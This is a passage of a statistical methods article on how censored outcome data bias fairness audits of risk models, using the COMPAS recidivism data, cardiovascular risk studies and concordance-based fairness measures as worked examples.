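PPV fell sharply in both groups, because the correction removed flagged people who had a new arrest and left every false positive in place. It fell further for white defendants, because the correction removed 175 of their 505 correct flags (35%), compared with 400 of 1,369 for Black defendants (29%). The surplus records had multiplied the odds that a flag was correct by 1.53 for white defendants and by 1.41 for Black defendants.

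Those unequal factors explain most of the change in the gap. If the surplus had multiplied both groups' odds by the overall factor of 1.44, a true gap of 6.0 points would have appeared as 5.8, but in ProPublica's file it is 3.8. We can't tell from the counts why the factors differ. Relatively more white defendants may have entered after April 2014, or white defendants who reoffended may have done so sooner.

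Barenstein lists accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, among the measures that the error hardly affects. Correcting the error changes accuracy by no more than two points for either group, but in opposite directions, so the gap between the groups doubles. COMPAS correctly classifies 72% of Black defendants who have a new arrest and only 55% of those who don't, so removing the surplus re-arrested people lowers its accuracy for Black defendants. For white defendants, it correctly classifies roughly half of those with a new arrest and 77% of those without, so removing the surplus raises its accuracy.

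### What the correction means for the dispute

ProPublica's main finding holds in the corrected data. Black defendants with no new arrest were still nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and the racial gap in missed re-arrests is slightly larger than ProPublica reported. The correction also strengthens ProPublica's criticism of the score's quality. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, meaning 61% of flagged defendants had a new arrest. In the corrected data the figure is 52%, and more than half of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest.

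Correcting the data weakens Northpointe's defence. In ProPublica's file, a simple 95% confidence interval for the PPV gap, treating the groups as independent samples, runs from almost exactly zero to 7.7 points, so an analyst could argue that the data are just about compatible with parity. In the corrected file, the interval runs from 1.6 to 10.4 points, which excludes parity.

The larger gap doesn't support the charge that COMPAS is biased against Black defendants, however. Flagged Black defendants are re-arrested more often than flagged white defendants, so by this measure COMPAS flags white defendants too readily. Barenstein also says that Northpointe had stressed how similar the score's accuracy was for the two groups, and that claim looks weaker with a gap of 6.5 points instead of 3.2.

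Correcting the data also changes calibration. Barenstein finds that ProPublica's file overstates the re-arrest rate at every one of the ten scores. Re-arrested people begin to outnumber the others at a score of a little over 5 in that file and almost 7 in the corrected one. A reader of the original charts would think a middling score meant roughly even odds of re-arrest, when the true odds were considerably lower.

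The error doesn't affect Chouldechova's theoretical argument, which requires only that the event rates differ. The rates in her data, 51% and 39%, are too high, but the corrected rates, 43% and 30%, differ by about as much.

### Including people by entry date

Barenstein's correction is an example of a procedure that works for any fixed horizon:

1. Take the date on which the outcome records end and subtract the horizon. For Broward County this gives 1 April 2014.
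2. Keep everyone who entered on or before that date, whatever happened to them afterwards.
3. Drop everyone who entered later, *including people whose event is already on record*.
4. Calculate the event rate by date of entry within each group. If it climbs towards 100% at the end, the outcome is still influencing who gets in.

Step 3 throws away known outcomes, so people resist it, but an evaluator who keeps those outcomes must also keep the event-free people who entered at the same time. In the 200-person example, the procedure keeps the 100 people who left prison 24 months before the study closed and drops the other 100, 30 of whom had a known re-arrest. Of the 100 people kept, 40 were re-arrested, which gives the correct rate of 40%.

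The procedure also removes the false 14-point gap that unequal follow-up produced in that example. It keeps 50 people from the group with shorter follow-up and 100 from the other, and the event rate is 40% in both.

For people who entered by the cut-off, the results are valid as long as none of them dropped out of the data for some other reason. To apply the results to people who entered later, the evaluator must also assume that the entry cohorts are alike. This looks reasonable in Broward County, where Barenstein finds a re-arrest rate of 38.4% among people screened in the first quarter of 2013 and between 35.2% and 35.5% in each of the next four quarters. The assumption would be a bad one if the police had started making many more arrests in 2014, or if the county had begun to screen a different kind of defendant.

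The Kaplan–Meier estimate makes a similar assumption from the start, but it uses all 10,331 people here, while inclusion by entry date keeps only 6,216. Dropping that many people may leave an evaluator with too few from a small minority group.

A shorter horizon is another way to keep more people. The last defendants in the Broward data were screened at the end of 2014, 15 months before the records end. With a one-year horizon, the evaluator could have kept all of them except those who spent too much of that time in prison. But a one-year horizon would test a different prediction. ProPublica chose two years because Northpointe's user guide says the score is meant to predict a new offence within two years.

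### What is still wrong with the corrected file

ProPublica's two-year follow-up counts only time outside jail and prison. Someone screened in June 2013 who then spent a year in prison for the original offence had less than two years at liberty by April 2016. ProPublica kept him in the data if he had a new arrest but dropped him if he did not, and Barenstein's main correction does not restore the people dropped this way. The original error therefore remains, on a smaller scale, among people who went to prison.

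Barenstein shows that among defendants with no new arrest, about 92% of those screened earliest had two years at liberty. The share falls to 88% for those screened in mid-January 2014 and 71% just before April. So overall, roughly one in ten of these defendants is missing, or about 400 people. If they all stayed free of arrest, putting them back would lower the re-arrest rate from 36.2% to about 34%, close to the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 34.2% from the fuller data. Barenstein attributes the gap between the two files' Kaplan–Meier estimates to the corrected file's exclusion of people screened after April 2014, but the missing prisoners may explain much of it.

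Leaving out these 400 people could also change the FPR. People who go to prison probably have higher scores than people who don't, in which case the FPR is too low without them. If one group spends more time in prison than the other, the gap between the two groups' FPRs will also be wrong, though nobody can tell by how much from the published counts.

Barenstein suggests going back to the fuller data, moving the cut-off to early January 2014 and keeping everyone screened before then, however long they spent in prison. With a cut-off of 15 January, he gets a re-arrest rate of 36.3%, almost the same as before. But he seems to have calculated this from ProPublica's two-year file, which lacks the imprisoned people whatever the cut-off. His check shows that the exact date makes little difference, but it can't show how much difference the missing people make.

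Other people are in the file with the wrong outcome. ProPublica's records came from Broward County and the Florida prison system. If a defendant moved to Georgia and was arrested again there, or died six months after his screening, the file may well count him as event-free. Barenstein says he does not know what happened to such people in the data. Choosing whom to include by entry date doesn't correct these errors, because these people entered early enough and their records look complete.

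There are also problems from before the two-year rule. ProPublica started with 11,757 pretrial defendants and left out 1,426 of them to reach 10,331. It could not find case information for some. But it also dropped the last 756 people in its numbering, for no reason that Barenstein could discover. And ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, which led to a wrong match in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. (Defendants whom a judge kept in jail are a separate difficulty, because detention itself hides the outcome.)

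### Whether researchers use the correction

Later reviews of the data accept Barenstein's finding. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey that counts COMPAS among the three most used datasets in the field, cites him and says that researchers must process the data further than ProPublica did. It describes the problem as data leakage. A model given the screening date will predict re-arrest perfectly for people screened after April 2014, because everyone in the file from that period was re-arrested.

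In 2021, Bao, Zhou and colleagues had already pointed out in *It's COMPASlicated* that re-arrested people were followed for a different length of time than other people. They class this flaw as a bias in the outcome variable, which isn't quite right, because the 998 outcomes are correct and the bias lies in who is in the sample. Methods for correcting mislabelled outcomes would therefore not remove this bias.

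Some researchers avoid ProPublica's processed file. *Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2024) used data on 5,759 defendants that another team had rebuilt from ProPublica's database and additional records. In its test sample, flagging everyone with a score of 4 or more produced more false positives than true positives. This fits the corrected PPV of 52% better than the original 61%, but the paper used a lower cut-off and recalculated the scores, so it isn't a direct test of the correction.

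*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) studies racial differences in the time until re-arrest, using the data on about 10,000 defendants. This kind of analysis does not need a two-year inclusion rule, so it avoids the error.

But others still use the uncorrected data. *Exploring Equality* (2025), which trains models to satisfy different definitions of fairness, reports a dataset of 7,214 defendants. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses a smaller version that ProPublica also published, with 6,172 people, of whom 2,809 (45.5%) had a new arrest, so the surplus is still there. The method lets a classifier abstain on hard cases to limit two error rates. The surplus probably does little harm here, because each rate depends only on people with the same outcome.

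The harm is greater in an audit of predictive parity. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether the PPV gap in the COMPAS data exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets in advance. It reports 2,174 flagged defendants in its main comparison and 3,317 in another. These are, respectively, the counts of flagged Black defendants and of all flagged defendants in ProPublica's uncorrected file; the corrected file has 1,774 and 2,694. The paper certifies with 90% confidence that the gap is at least 2.51 points, so an auditor would declare a violation at a tolerance of one point but not at three.

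The correction reverses the second verdict. A simple normal approximation reproduces the bound of 2.51 points from ProPublica's counts and gives about 4.5 points with the corrected counts. Like the method of Tang and colleagues, this approximation treats the PPV for white defendants as known exactly. Allowing for uncertainty in that PPV as well lowers the bound to about 3.1 points, still just above the tolerance.

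## Weighting known outcomes to stand in for censored ones

Choosing people by entry date gives the right event rate but throws away known outcomes, including 998 re-arrests in Broward County. An evaluator can keep those outcomes with inverse probability of censoring weighting. A person who had a 50% chance of staying under observation long enough for the outcome to be known counts twice, the second time for a similar person whose outcome nobody saw.

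### How to calculate the weights

The evaluator first estimates G(t), the chance of still being under observation at time t, using the Kaplan–Meier method with censoring treated as the event. At each time when somebody is censored, the evaluator calculates the share of people still under observation and not yet re-arrested who remain uncensored, then multiplies these shares together. People who are re-arrested leave the count without lowering G.

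Each person then gets a censoring weight:

- 1/G(t) if they had the event at time t, before the horizon h
- 1/G(h) if they reached the horizon event-free
- 0 if they were censored before the horizon

The evaluator uses the same definitions of the fairness measures but adds up weights instead of counting people. The true positive rate (TPR) is the total weight of flagged people with the event divided by the total weight of everyone with the event. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the same numerator divided by the total weight of everyone flagged. To check calibration, the evaluator computes the weighted event rate among people with similar predicted risks.

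In the example of 200 people released from prison, 60 were re-arrested in the first 14 months, before anyone was censored, so each has a weight of 1. At month 14, 140 people were still under observation and had not been re-arrested. The study closed for 70 of them, so G falls to 0.5. The ten people re-arrested later and the 60 who reached 24 months without a re-arrest each get a weight of 2. The weights add up to 60 + 20 + 120 = 200. People who were re-arrested account for 80 of that total, which gives the correct rate of 40%.

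The Kaplan–Meier method gave the same answer, and it always will if the evaluator estimates G this way. The advantage of weights is that each applies to one person, so an evaluator can use them in any measure that is a ratio of counts.

The evaluator still needs people with a weight of zero in the file to estimate G. ProPublica's two-year file doesn't include them, so weighting would change nothing there.

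### Weighting group B

In the two-group example, A and B have identical outcomes, but only B has censored records. Weighting restores B's original numbers:

| Outcome in B | Known outcomes | Of these, flagged | G | Weight | Weighted total | Weighted flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early event | 135 | 108 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 150 | 120 |
| Late event | 105 | 63 | 0.7 | 1.43 | 150 | 90 |
| No event | 350 | 70 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 700 | 140 |

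The weighted TPR is 210/300 = 0.70 and the weighted PPV is 210/350 = 0.60. Both match group A's values, so the false 11-point gap in PPV disappears.

The false positive rate (FPR) is 0.20 with or without the weights. Everyone without the event has the same weight, 1/G(h), which cancels out of the ratio. If G depends only on the group, weighting doesn't change any group's FPR, so the audit gives the same FPRs as it would if the censored records were dropped.

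### One set of weights for both groups

An evaluator might estimate a single G from all 2,000 people. Nobody in A is censored, so the pooled values of G are halfway between 1 and B's values: 0.95 for early events, 0.85 for late events and 0.75 for people without the event. These weights leave the false gap in place:

| Measure | True value in A and B | Censored records dropped, A / B | Pooled weights, A / B |
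|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.36 |
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.67 |

Pooled weights lower the odds of PPV by 17% in group A and 18% in group B, so they barely change the ratio of those odds between the groups. The gap in PPV is 11.4 points, slightly larger than the 11.0-point gap from dropping the censored records. After weighting, the results are wrong for both groups, whereas before they were correct for group A.

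The pooled weights are right for the two groups combined and give a PPV of exactly 0.60, so an evaluator who checks only the overall results will miss the mistake. A better check is to add up the weights within each group. Each total should be close to the number of people in the group, which is 1,000 here, but the totals are 1,268 in A and 732 in B.

The solution is to estimate G separately in each group. *Towards Fair Predictions* does this for its concordance measure, where the weight for a pair of people from different groups uses both groups' values of G. An evaluator can also fit a single censoring model to everyone, as long as it includes group as a variable and allows the timing of censoring to differ between groups.

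### When group is not enough

Separate weights for each group are enough only if, within a group, censoring is unrelated to both the event time and the risk score. *Towards Fair Predictions* states this as an assumption, and medical data can easily violate it. Suppose researchers want to know the risk of a heart attack without treatment, so they treat patients as censored once they start taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Doctors prescribe statins mostly to patients who look likely to have a heart attack, and the model will probably flag many of the same patients.

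For example, a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients in one group. Of the flagged patients, 100 will have a heart attack, as will 80 of the 800 unflagged patients, so the TPR is 100/180, or 56%. In the first month, before anyone has a heart attack, half of the flagged patients and a tenth of the unflagged ones start statins. Among the patients who remain, 122 have a heart attack, and the model flagged 50 of them, or 41%.

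Weights based only on the group don't change the TPR here, because G is 0.82 for everyone after the first month and so every remaining patient gets the same weight. If the evaluator estimates G separately for flagged and unflagged patients, the weights are 1/0.5 and 1/0.9. The 50 flagged heart attacks then count as 100 and the 72 unflagged ones as 80, which brings the TPR back to 56%.

The censoring model should therefore include any recorded variable that predicts both leaving and the event. The score from the model being evaluated is sensible to include, since the evaluator always has it and the measures depend on it. With many variables, a separate Kaplan–Meier estimate for every combination of values becomes impractical, so researchers estimate G with a regression or a neural network.

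### What the weights assume

Weighting relies on two main assumptions. One is that the censoring is not informative, given the variables in the censoring model.

Everyone must also have some chance of being observed for long enough. If researchers followed nobody in a group for more than 15 months, G(24) is zero for that group and there is no one to weight. This problem is more likely when G depends on more variables. In Broward County, for example, nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have two years of follow-up, so if G depends on the screening date, G(24) is zero for all of these defendants. The evaluator has to leave the date out and assume, as the Kaplan–Meier estimate does, that people screened at different times are alike.

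*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) makes similar assumptions for outcomes hidden by a past decision. It notes that researchers can use the data to partly test whether everyone had a chance of being observed, but cannot directly test whether people with missing outcomes are like those whose outcomes were observed.

### The cost in small groups

Weighting makes estimates less precise when a few people have very large weights. A standard rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this rule, the 590 people with known outcomes in group B give about as much precision as 562 equally weighted people, so the loss is small.

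The problem can be much worse in a small group with heavy censoring. Suppose the evaluator knows the outcomes of 11 flagged people. Ten had early events and have weights of about 1. The other reached the horizon event-free when G was 0.05, so has a weight of 20. The estimated PPV is 10/30, or 33%. If that one person had moved away, the estimate would have been 100%, and if a second event-free person had stayed, it would have been 20%. By the rule of thumb, these 11 people give about as much precision as two equally weighted people.

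A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients* (2025), which estimates the event rate among cancer patients that a model selects as low-risk, caps a small share of the weights, such as the most extreme 1%. Capping makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias. In the example of 11 people, a cap of 10 would raise the estimated PPV from 33% to 50%. Small or heavily censored groups are more likely to have extreme weights, so a cap can affect one group much more than another. Evaluators who use a cap should report how many people it affects in each group.

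Small groups also limit the censoring model, because a minority group may need its own model but be too small to support a detailed one. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which evaluates a model of cardiovascular risk, estimates some of its weights separately for patients on different treatments. In the three smaller treatment groups, it leaves out the interactions between age and other predictors to reduce overfitting.

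### Doubly robust estimates

An evaluator can also fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. In the 200-person example, ten of the 70 people who stayed under observation after month 14 were re-arrested by month 24. If each of the 70 censored people had the same one-in-seven chance, ten of them would be re-arrested. Adding these to the 70 observed re-arrests gives 80 out of 200, or 40% again.

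A doubly robust estimator combines predictions with weights, and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. It first predicts how many of the 140 people who were event-free at month 14 will be re-arrested by month 24. It then weights the prediction errors for the 70 who stayed and uses them to correct the total.

Suppose the prediction model wrongly gives everyone a two-in-seven chance of late re-arrest. It then predicts 40 late re-arrests among the 140 people, when the true number is 20. Among the 70 who stayed, it predicts 20 when there were 10, which is 10 too many. Each of these 70 people has a weight of 2, so the correction is 2 × 10 = 20, and the estimate falls from 40 to the correct 20.

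Now suppose the predictions are right, but the evaluator uses a weight of 1.5 instead of 2. The model predicts 20 re-arrests among the 140 people, including 10 among the 70 who stayed. Ten of those 70 were in fact re-arrested, so the total error is zero, and multiplying it by the wrong weight leaves the estimate at 20.

In real data people leave at many different times, so the estimator has to update its predictions during follow-up. A man who has gone 14 months without an event has a different remaining risk from a man who has gone two. *Distribution-Free Selection* uses both plain weights and a doubly robust version. Each method replaces every patient's outcome, known or missing, with a calculated number, then averages these numbers over the patients the model selects. Averaging over the flagged people in a group gives the group's PPV. Dividing the flagged people's total by the whole group's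 total gives its TPR.

Doubly robust estimates can also be more precise than estimates from weighting alone, because censored people contribute their features and their event-free time. But the model used to predict the censored outcomes should not be the model under evaluation, because filling in a model's own predictions would make it look well calibrated for the people whose outcomes were censored.

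These estimators can't correct for informative censoring, since the weights and the predictions both assume there is none. The weights and predictions can also both be wrong, for instance if an evaluator bases them on the same incomplete list of variables.

Fairness researchers have begun to use this weighting for related kinds of missing outcomes. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses it to estimate the average difference between outcomes and predicted risks in each subgroup. Ulichney and Coston use it to predict a model's average error in a new hospital when some outcomes are missing because of doctors' past decisions. On intensive care records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that correct only for the missing outcomes or only for the change of hospital. Ulichney and Coston did not measure gaps between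 groups.

### Heart disease audits with weights

The clearest examples of fairness audits that use censoring weights are Stanford studies of models that predict ten-year cardiovascular risk. American guidelines recommend considering statins for patients whose risk is above 7.5%.

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), Pfohl, Xu and colleagues used insurance claims for patients aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. They treated patients as censored when they started statins, died or left their insurance plan. Because these events depend on a patient's health, the researchers estimated G with neural networks that used all the features in the risk model. They then weighted every evaluation measure.

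Their standard model modestly overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group. At a fixed cut-off, Black patients had the highest TPR and FPR and Asian patients had the lowest, in line with how often each group had the disease. Training the model to equalise these rates narrowed the gaps, but strong versions of the constraint worsened calibration and reduced the benefit of treatment decisions based on the model. The main article gives only weighted results, so it doesn't show how much the weighting changed them.

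The choice of fairness measure affects how much censored records matter. In his thesis defence slides, *Recommendations for algorithmic fairness assessments of predictive models in healthcare*, Pfohl (2021) advises evaluators to prioritise calibration and not to assume that differences in TPR, FPR or PPV are a problem. Calibration is sensitive to censoring even when error rates are not, so evaluators who follow this advice have more reason to handle censored records properly.

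Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, report how many people were censored in each group. They combined six long-running studies with 25,619 participants and estimated G separately in four groups:

| Group | People | Censored within ten years | Weighted ten-year event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2,931 | 13.1% | 8.2% |
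| Black women | 4,426 | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| Non-Black men | 8,569 | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| Non-Black women | 9,693 | 6.5% | 6.0% |

Foryciarz and colleagues compared predicted risk with the weighted event rate at the 7.5% cut-off. The standard deviation of the calibration error across the four groups was 1.8 percentage points with an existing set of equations and 0.4 points with their own model. Recalibrating the model in each group improved overall calibration at that cut-off but widened the gaps in false negative rates.

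The study also shows how imprecise the results can be for a small group. The test set was a tenth of the data, so it included only about 290 Black men, of whom perhaps 24 would have had the event. At the higher cut-off of 20%, the recalibrated model appeared to underestimate their risk by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval running from an underestimate of 20 points to an overestimate of 1.

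The choice of weighted method can change the apparent gap between groups. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* measures the calibration of a single model in three ways. With one method, the average difference between predicted and observed risk is 3.9 points for men and 0.9 for women, a gap of 3 points. With another, the differences are 1.0 and 0.5, a gap of half a point.

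### Recent audits without weights

Several audits published in 2026 test PREVENT, a newer set of cardiovascular risk equations from the American Heart Association, and handle censoring in other ways. In *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, Gauen, Petito and colleagues (2026) studied 161,202 members of a Californian health system aged 30 to 39. Average follow-up was 6.8 to 7.5 years across racial and ethnic groups, so many members lacked a ten-year outcome. The researchers estimated the observed risk in each group with the Kaplan–Meier method, which is equivalent to weighting by group. Predicted risk was 54% of observed risk for Black members and between 96% and 107% for the other groups.

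If events came at a steady rate, counting censored members as event-free would have made the observed risk 25% to 32% too low. The ratio for Black members would have been between 0.7 and 0.8, and PREVENT would have seemed to overestimate risk in every other group by more than a quarter. Gauen and colleagues avoided this in their calibration results, but they don't describe a similar adjustment in their methods section for the TPR and PPV they also report.

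In *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 23,795 patients with type 2 diabetes. They used concordance to compare groups because it can handle censored records. To check calibration, they compared predicted three-year risks with "observed event rates", and they do not mention adjusting for censoring. This could matter a great deal because 77% of patients in their training data had less than three years of follow-up and only 28% had an event, so at least about 49% were censored before three years.

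Yang and colleagues found that PREVENT overestimated risk, which an evaluator would expect to see after counting censored patients as event-free. However, their own model, which accounts for censoring in training, looked well calibrated on the same data, so censoring is less likely to explain the result for PREVENT.

### Dropped and weighted results on the same data

None of these audits reports its fairness measures both with censored records dropped and with weights, and no published study seems to do so. The closest is an audit of PREVENT by Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. They analysed 166,088 patients twice, first using the time to an event, with censoring, and then using a yes-or-no outcome. The yes-or-no analysis seems to count everyone without a recorded event as event-free, although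 average follow-up was 7.1 years and the model predicts ten-year risk.

The order of the ethnic groups reversed between the two analyses. On a measure of how well the model ranks members of a group against the whole population, the model scored 0.84 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for others in the first analysis, but 0.71 and 0.79 in the second. Wang and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to censoring, and the two analyses also compare different pairs of patients, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to censoring.

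The figures from Foryciarz and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what dropping the censored records would have done in their data. If events were spread evenly over the ten years and people left at a steady rate, dropping them would raise the event rate from 8.2% to 8.7% for Black men and from 10.4% to 10.8% for non-Black men. The gap would shrink slightly, from 2.2 points to 2.0. A perfectly calibrated model would also seem to underestimate risk a little. Among people with a predicted risk of 7.5%, the measured event rate would be 8.0% for Black men and 7.7% for non-Black women.

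These errors are small because few people were censored. But in one of the six studies, which enrolled older people, 28% of Black men and 17% of other men were censored. The weighted event rates in that study are 30.9% for Black men and 32.0% for other men. By the same calculation, dropping the censored records would raise these to about 36% and 35%, so Black men would appear to have a higher risk rather than a lower one. The study had only 181 Black men, so either difference could easily be due to chance.

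## Measuring fairness by ranking, with censored records kept

An evaluator can also use a censored person's own record by calculating concordance, the share of comparable pairs that the model orders correctly. Suppose two women and two men leave prison, and a model scores their risk of re-arrest from 1 to 10:

| Person | Months under observation | What the record shows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
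| Ana | 6 | Re-arrest | 7 |
| Ben | 14 | No re-arrest so far | 8 |
| Cara | 20 | Re-arrest | 5 |
| Dan | 24 | No re-arrest so far | 3 |

### Which pairs are comparable

A censored person is comparable only with people who had the event earlier, so Ben is comparable with Ana but not with Cara or Dan. Ana is also comparable with Cara and Dan, and Cara with Dan, so four of the six pairs are comparable. *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the rule with the same pattern of events and censored times.

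The model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, a concordance of 75%. Its one error is scoring Ben higher than Ana. If the evaluator drops Ben because his two-year outcome is unknown, that error is no longer counted and concordance rises to 100%. If the evaluator counts Ben as event-free for the full two years, Cara and Ben become comparable, the model gets that pair wrong too, and concordance falls to 60%. The true concordance is 83% if Ben was re-arrested in month 16, and 60% if he was not re-arrested within the two years.

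### Concordance imparity

Zhang and Weiss turned concordance into a fairness measure. For each group, they take every comparable pair that includes a member of the group and calculate the share that the model orders correctly, counting a tied score as half right. Concordance imparity is the largest difference in this share between any two groups.

Ana and Cara appear in comparable pairs five times in total, counting the Ana–Cara pair once for each, and the model ranks four of the five correctly, or 80%. Ben and Dan appear three times, and the model ranks two of the three correctly, or 67%. The imparity is 13 percentage points. Without Ben, both groups would have a concordance of 100% and the imparity would be zero.

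A pair of one woman and one man counts towards both groups' figures, so ranking it wrongly lowers both. If the two groups are the same size and have similar event times and follow-up, these mixed pairs make up half of each group's total, and the imparity is only half the difference between concordance among women and concordance among men.

If nobody is censored and the outcome is yes or no, each group's concordance becomes a version of the area under the curve (AUC). Concordance imparity therefore extends the familiar comparison of AUC between groups. It has the same limitation of depending only on the order of the scores, so doubling every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

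### A calibration test for each group

Zhang and Weiss therefore added a second measure, which they call fair calibration. For each group, the evaluator sorts people into ten bins by their predicted probability of being event-free at a chosen time, then uses the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the true probability in each bin. A Hosmer–Lemeshow test adds up the discrepancies:

Σ n × (observed − predicted)² / (predicted × (1 − predicted)),

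where n is the number of people in the bin. The model passes if the test finds no significant error in any group (p ≥ 0.05). It can also pass with significant errors, as long as a further test finds the errors similar across groups.

Small groups pass this test easily. A bin of 20 people with a predicted probability of 30% and an observed one of 45% adds about 2 to the total, and a group usually fails only when its total reaches about 16 to 18. With 2,000 people in the bin, the same error adds 214. The formula also treats all n people as fully observed, but censoring makes the Kaplan–Meier estimate noisier, so a heavily censored group can fail by chance. Reporting the size of the errors with confidence intervals avoids both problems.

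### The experiments

Zhang and Weiss used these measures to test a new model, a random survival forest that they trained to keep concordance imparity low. (A random survival forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to event times.) They compared it with an ordinary forest and four other models on four datasets:

| Dataset | Event | People | Censored | Groups | Imparity, ordinary forest | Imparity, fair forest |
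|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | Death of a seriously ill hospital patient | 8,873 | 32.0% | Gender | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| ROSSI | Re-arrest after prison | 432 | 73.6% | Race | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| COMPAS | Re-arrest | 10,325 | 73.2% | Race | 25.3 | 9.6 |
| KKBOX | Cancelling a subscription | 2,814,735 | 34.7% | Gender | 21.1 | 14.4 |

On all four datasets, the fair forest had the lowest imparity of the six models and passed the calibration test. It had the best overall concordance on three. On COMPAS, the ordinary forest's concordance was 54.8% for Black defendants, barely better than guessing, and 80.1% for the comparison group. The fair forest raised concordance to 68.9% for Black defendants and lowered it to 78.5% for the comparison group.

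These imparities are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. Overall concordance is a weighted average of the groups' figures, and about half of the COMPAS defendants are Black. Concordance for the other defendants would have to be about 90%, not 80%, to produce the overall 72.6% that Zhang and Weiss report for the ordinary forest. With two groups of similar size, an imparity of 25 points would also mean that concordance differs by about 50 points between Black defendants and the others.

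Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, used the same algorithm and got much smaller numbers. For a standard Cox model on SUPPORT, they report an imparity between men and women of 1.4 points, against 17.5 in Zhang and Weiss. Hu and Chen's sample is slightly different and their model ranks patients less well overall, but neither seems enough to explain a twelvefold difference. Zhang and Weiss may have calculated imparity differently. The formula in their earlier paper does not specify which member of a pair had the event first, and counting only pairs in which the group's member had it first can produce much larger gaps.

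### Whether the experiments test the claim

Even if the numbers are right, they are not a test of the claim about dropping censored records, because Zhang and Weiss calculate each measure only once for each of six models. They do not compare the same model's results with and without those records.

Zhang and Weiss come closest to testing whether censoring information matters when they compare their fair forest with two fair Cox models by Keya and colleagues, whose fairness measures leave that information out. On COMPAS, the better Cox model had an imparity of 11.8 points, against 9.6 for the forest. Zhang and Weiss conclude that fairness methods need the survival information. But the forest and the Cox model also differ in type, and Zhang and Weiss trained the forest to do well on the measure they used for the comparison.

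Their objection to Keya and colleagues' measures is also weaker than it sounds. As Hu and Chen explain, those measures use only the model's predictions, not outcomes. An evaluator can therefore calculate them for everyone, as with demographic parity, so censoring cannot bias them. Hu and Chen object more convincingly that shrinking all of a Cox model's coefficients makes it look fairer by these measures without changing how it ranks anyone.

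The other papers from this group do not fill the gap. The 2021 paper adds a theoretical analysis of how fairness and censoring interact, but presents its experiments as a test of the new measures and the new model. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with four survival models and a variant of that method. Their fairness measure does not use anyone's outcome. For each person, it ranks everyone else by similarity of features and again by similarity of predicted risk, then checks whether the two rankings agree.

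### What the share censored leaves out

ROSSI and COMPAS have almost the same share of censored records, but the records are censored for different reasons. In ROSSI, the Maryland prison data, every censored person completed a one-year follow-up without a re-arrest. An evaluator who uses a one-year horizon and drops only people with unknown outcomes will therefore drop nobody from ROSSI.

An evaluator who removes everyone without an observed event loses 85% of the comparable pairs in ROSSI. Ignoring ties, the 114 people who were re-arrested form 6,441 pairs with one another and 36,252 pairs with the 318 censored people, who were not re-arrested. Removing the censored people leaves only the 6,441.

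In the COMPAS data, follow-up ranged from about 15 months for the last people screened to more than three years for the first. Some censored defendants were therefore observed for much longer than others, so the comparable pairs are not typical of all pairs.

### Why comparable pairs need weights

A pair is comparable only if both people are still under observation when the first of them has the event. If each person has a chance G(t) of still being under observation at time t, and they leave independently, a pair whose first event happens at t has a chance G(t)² of being comparable. Early events are already over-represented among people with known outcomes, and the squaring makes them even more over-represented among comparable pairs.

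Suppose that in half of all pairs the first event comes early, and the model orders 80% of these correctly. In the other half it comes late, and the model orders 60% correctly. The true concordance is 70%. In group B of the earlier example, the chance of still being under observation was 90% at an early event and 70% at a late one, so the evaluator can compare 81% of the early pairs and 49% of the late ones. The measured concordance is then 72.5%. If the chance at a late event were 30%, the measured concordance would be 78%. For a group with the same outcomes and complete follow-up, it would be 70%, so the evaluator would report a gap that does not exist.

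*Towards Fair Predictions* corrects this with censoring weights. If the first event in a pair comes at time t, and the two people belong to groups a and b, the pair gets a weight of

1 / (Gₐ(t) × G_b(t)),

with G estimated separately in each group. In the example, early pairs get a weight of 1/0.81 and late pairs 1/0.49, which restores the 70%. The paper proves that the weighted estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, provided that censoring within each group is unrelated to both the event time and the score.

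The estimate uses only pairs whose first event comes before a cut-off time, because a few late pairs could otherwise have enormous weights. So the evaluator has to choose a cut-off, although a common argument for concordance is that it doesn't require one. If the model ranks early events better than late ones, an earlier cut-off will make it look better.

### Which group the model puts first

The paper's main contribution is to separate pairs by who had the event first. For groups a and b, the group-conditional concordance index is

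P(score of i > score of j), given that i is in a, j is in b, and i had the event first.

Swapping a and b gives a different number. In the four-person example, a woman had the event first in three comparable pairs with a man, and the model ordered two of those pairs correctly. Neither man had an observed event, so there are no comparable pairs in which a man had the event first. The evaluator therefore can't tell how well the model ranks men who are re-arrested before women.

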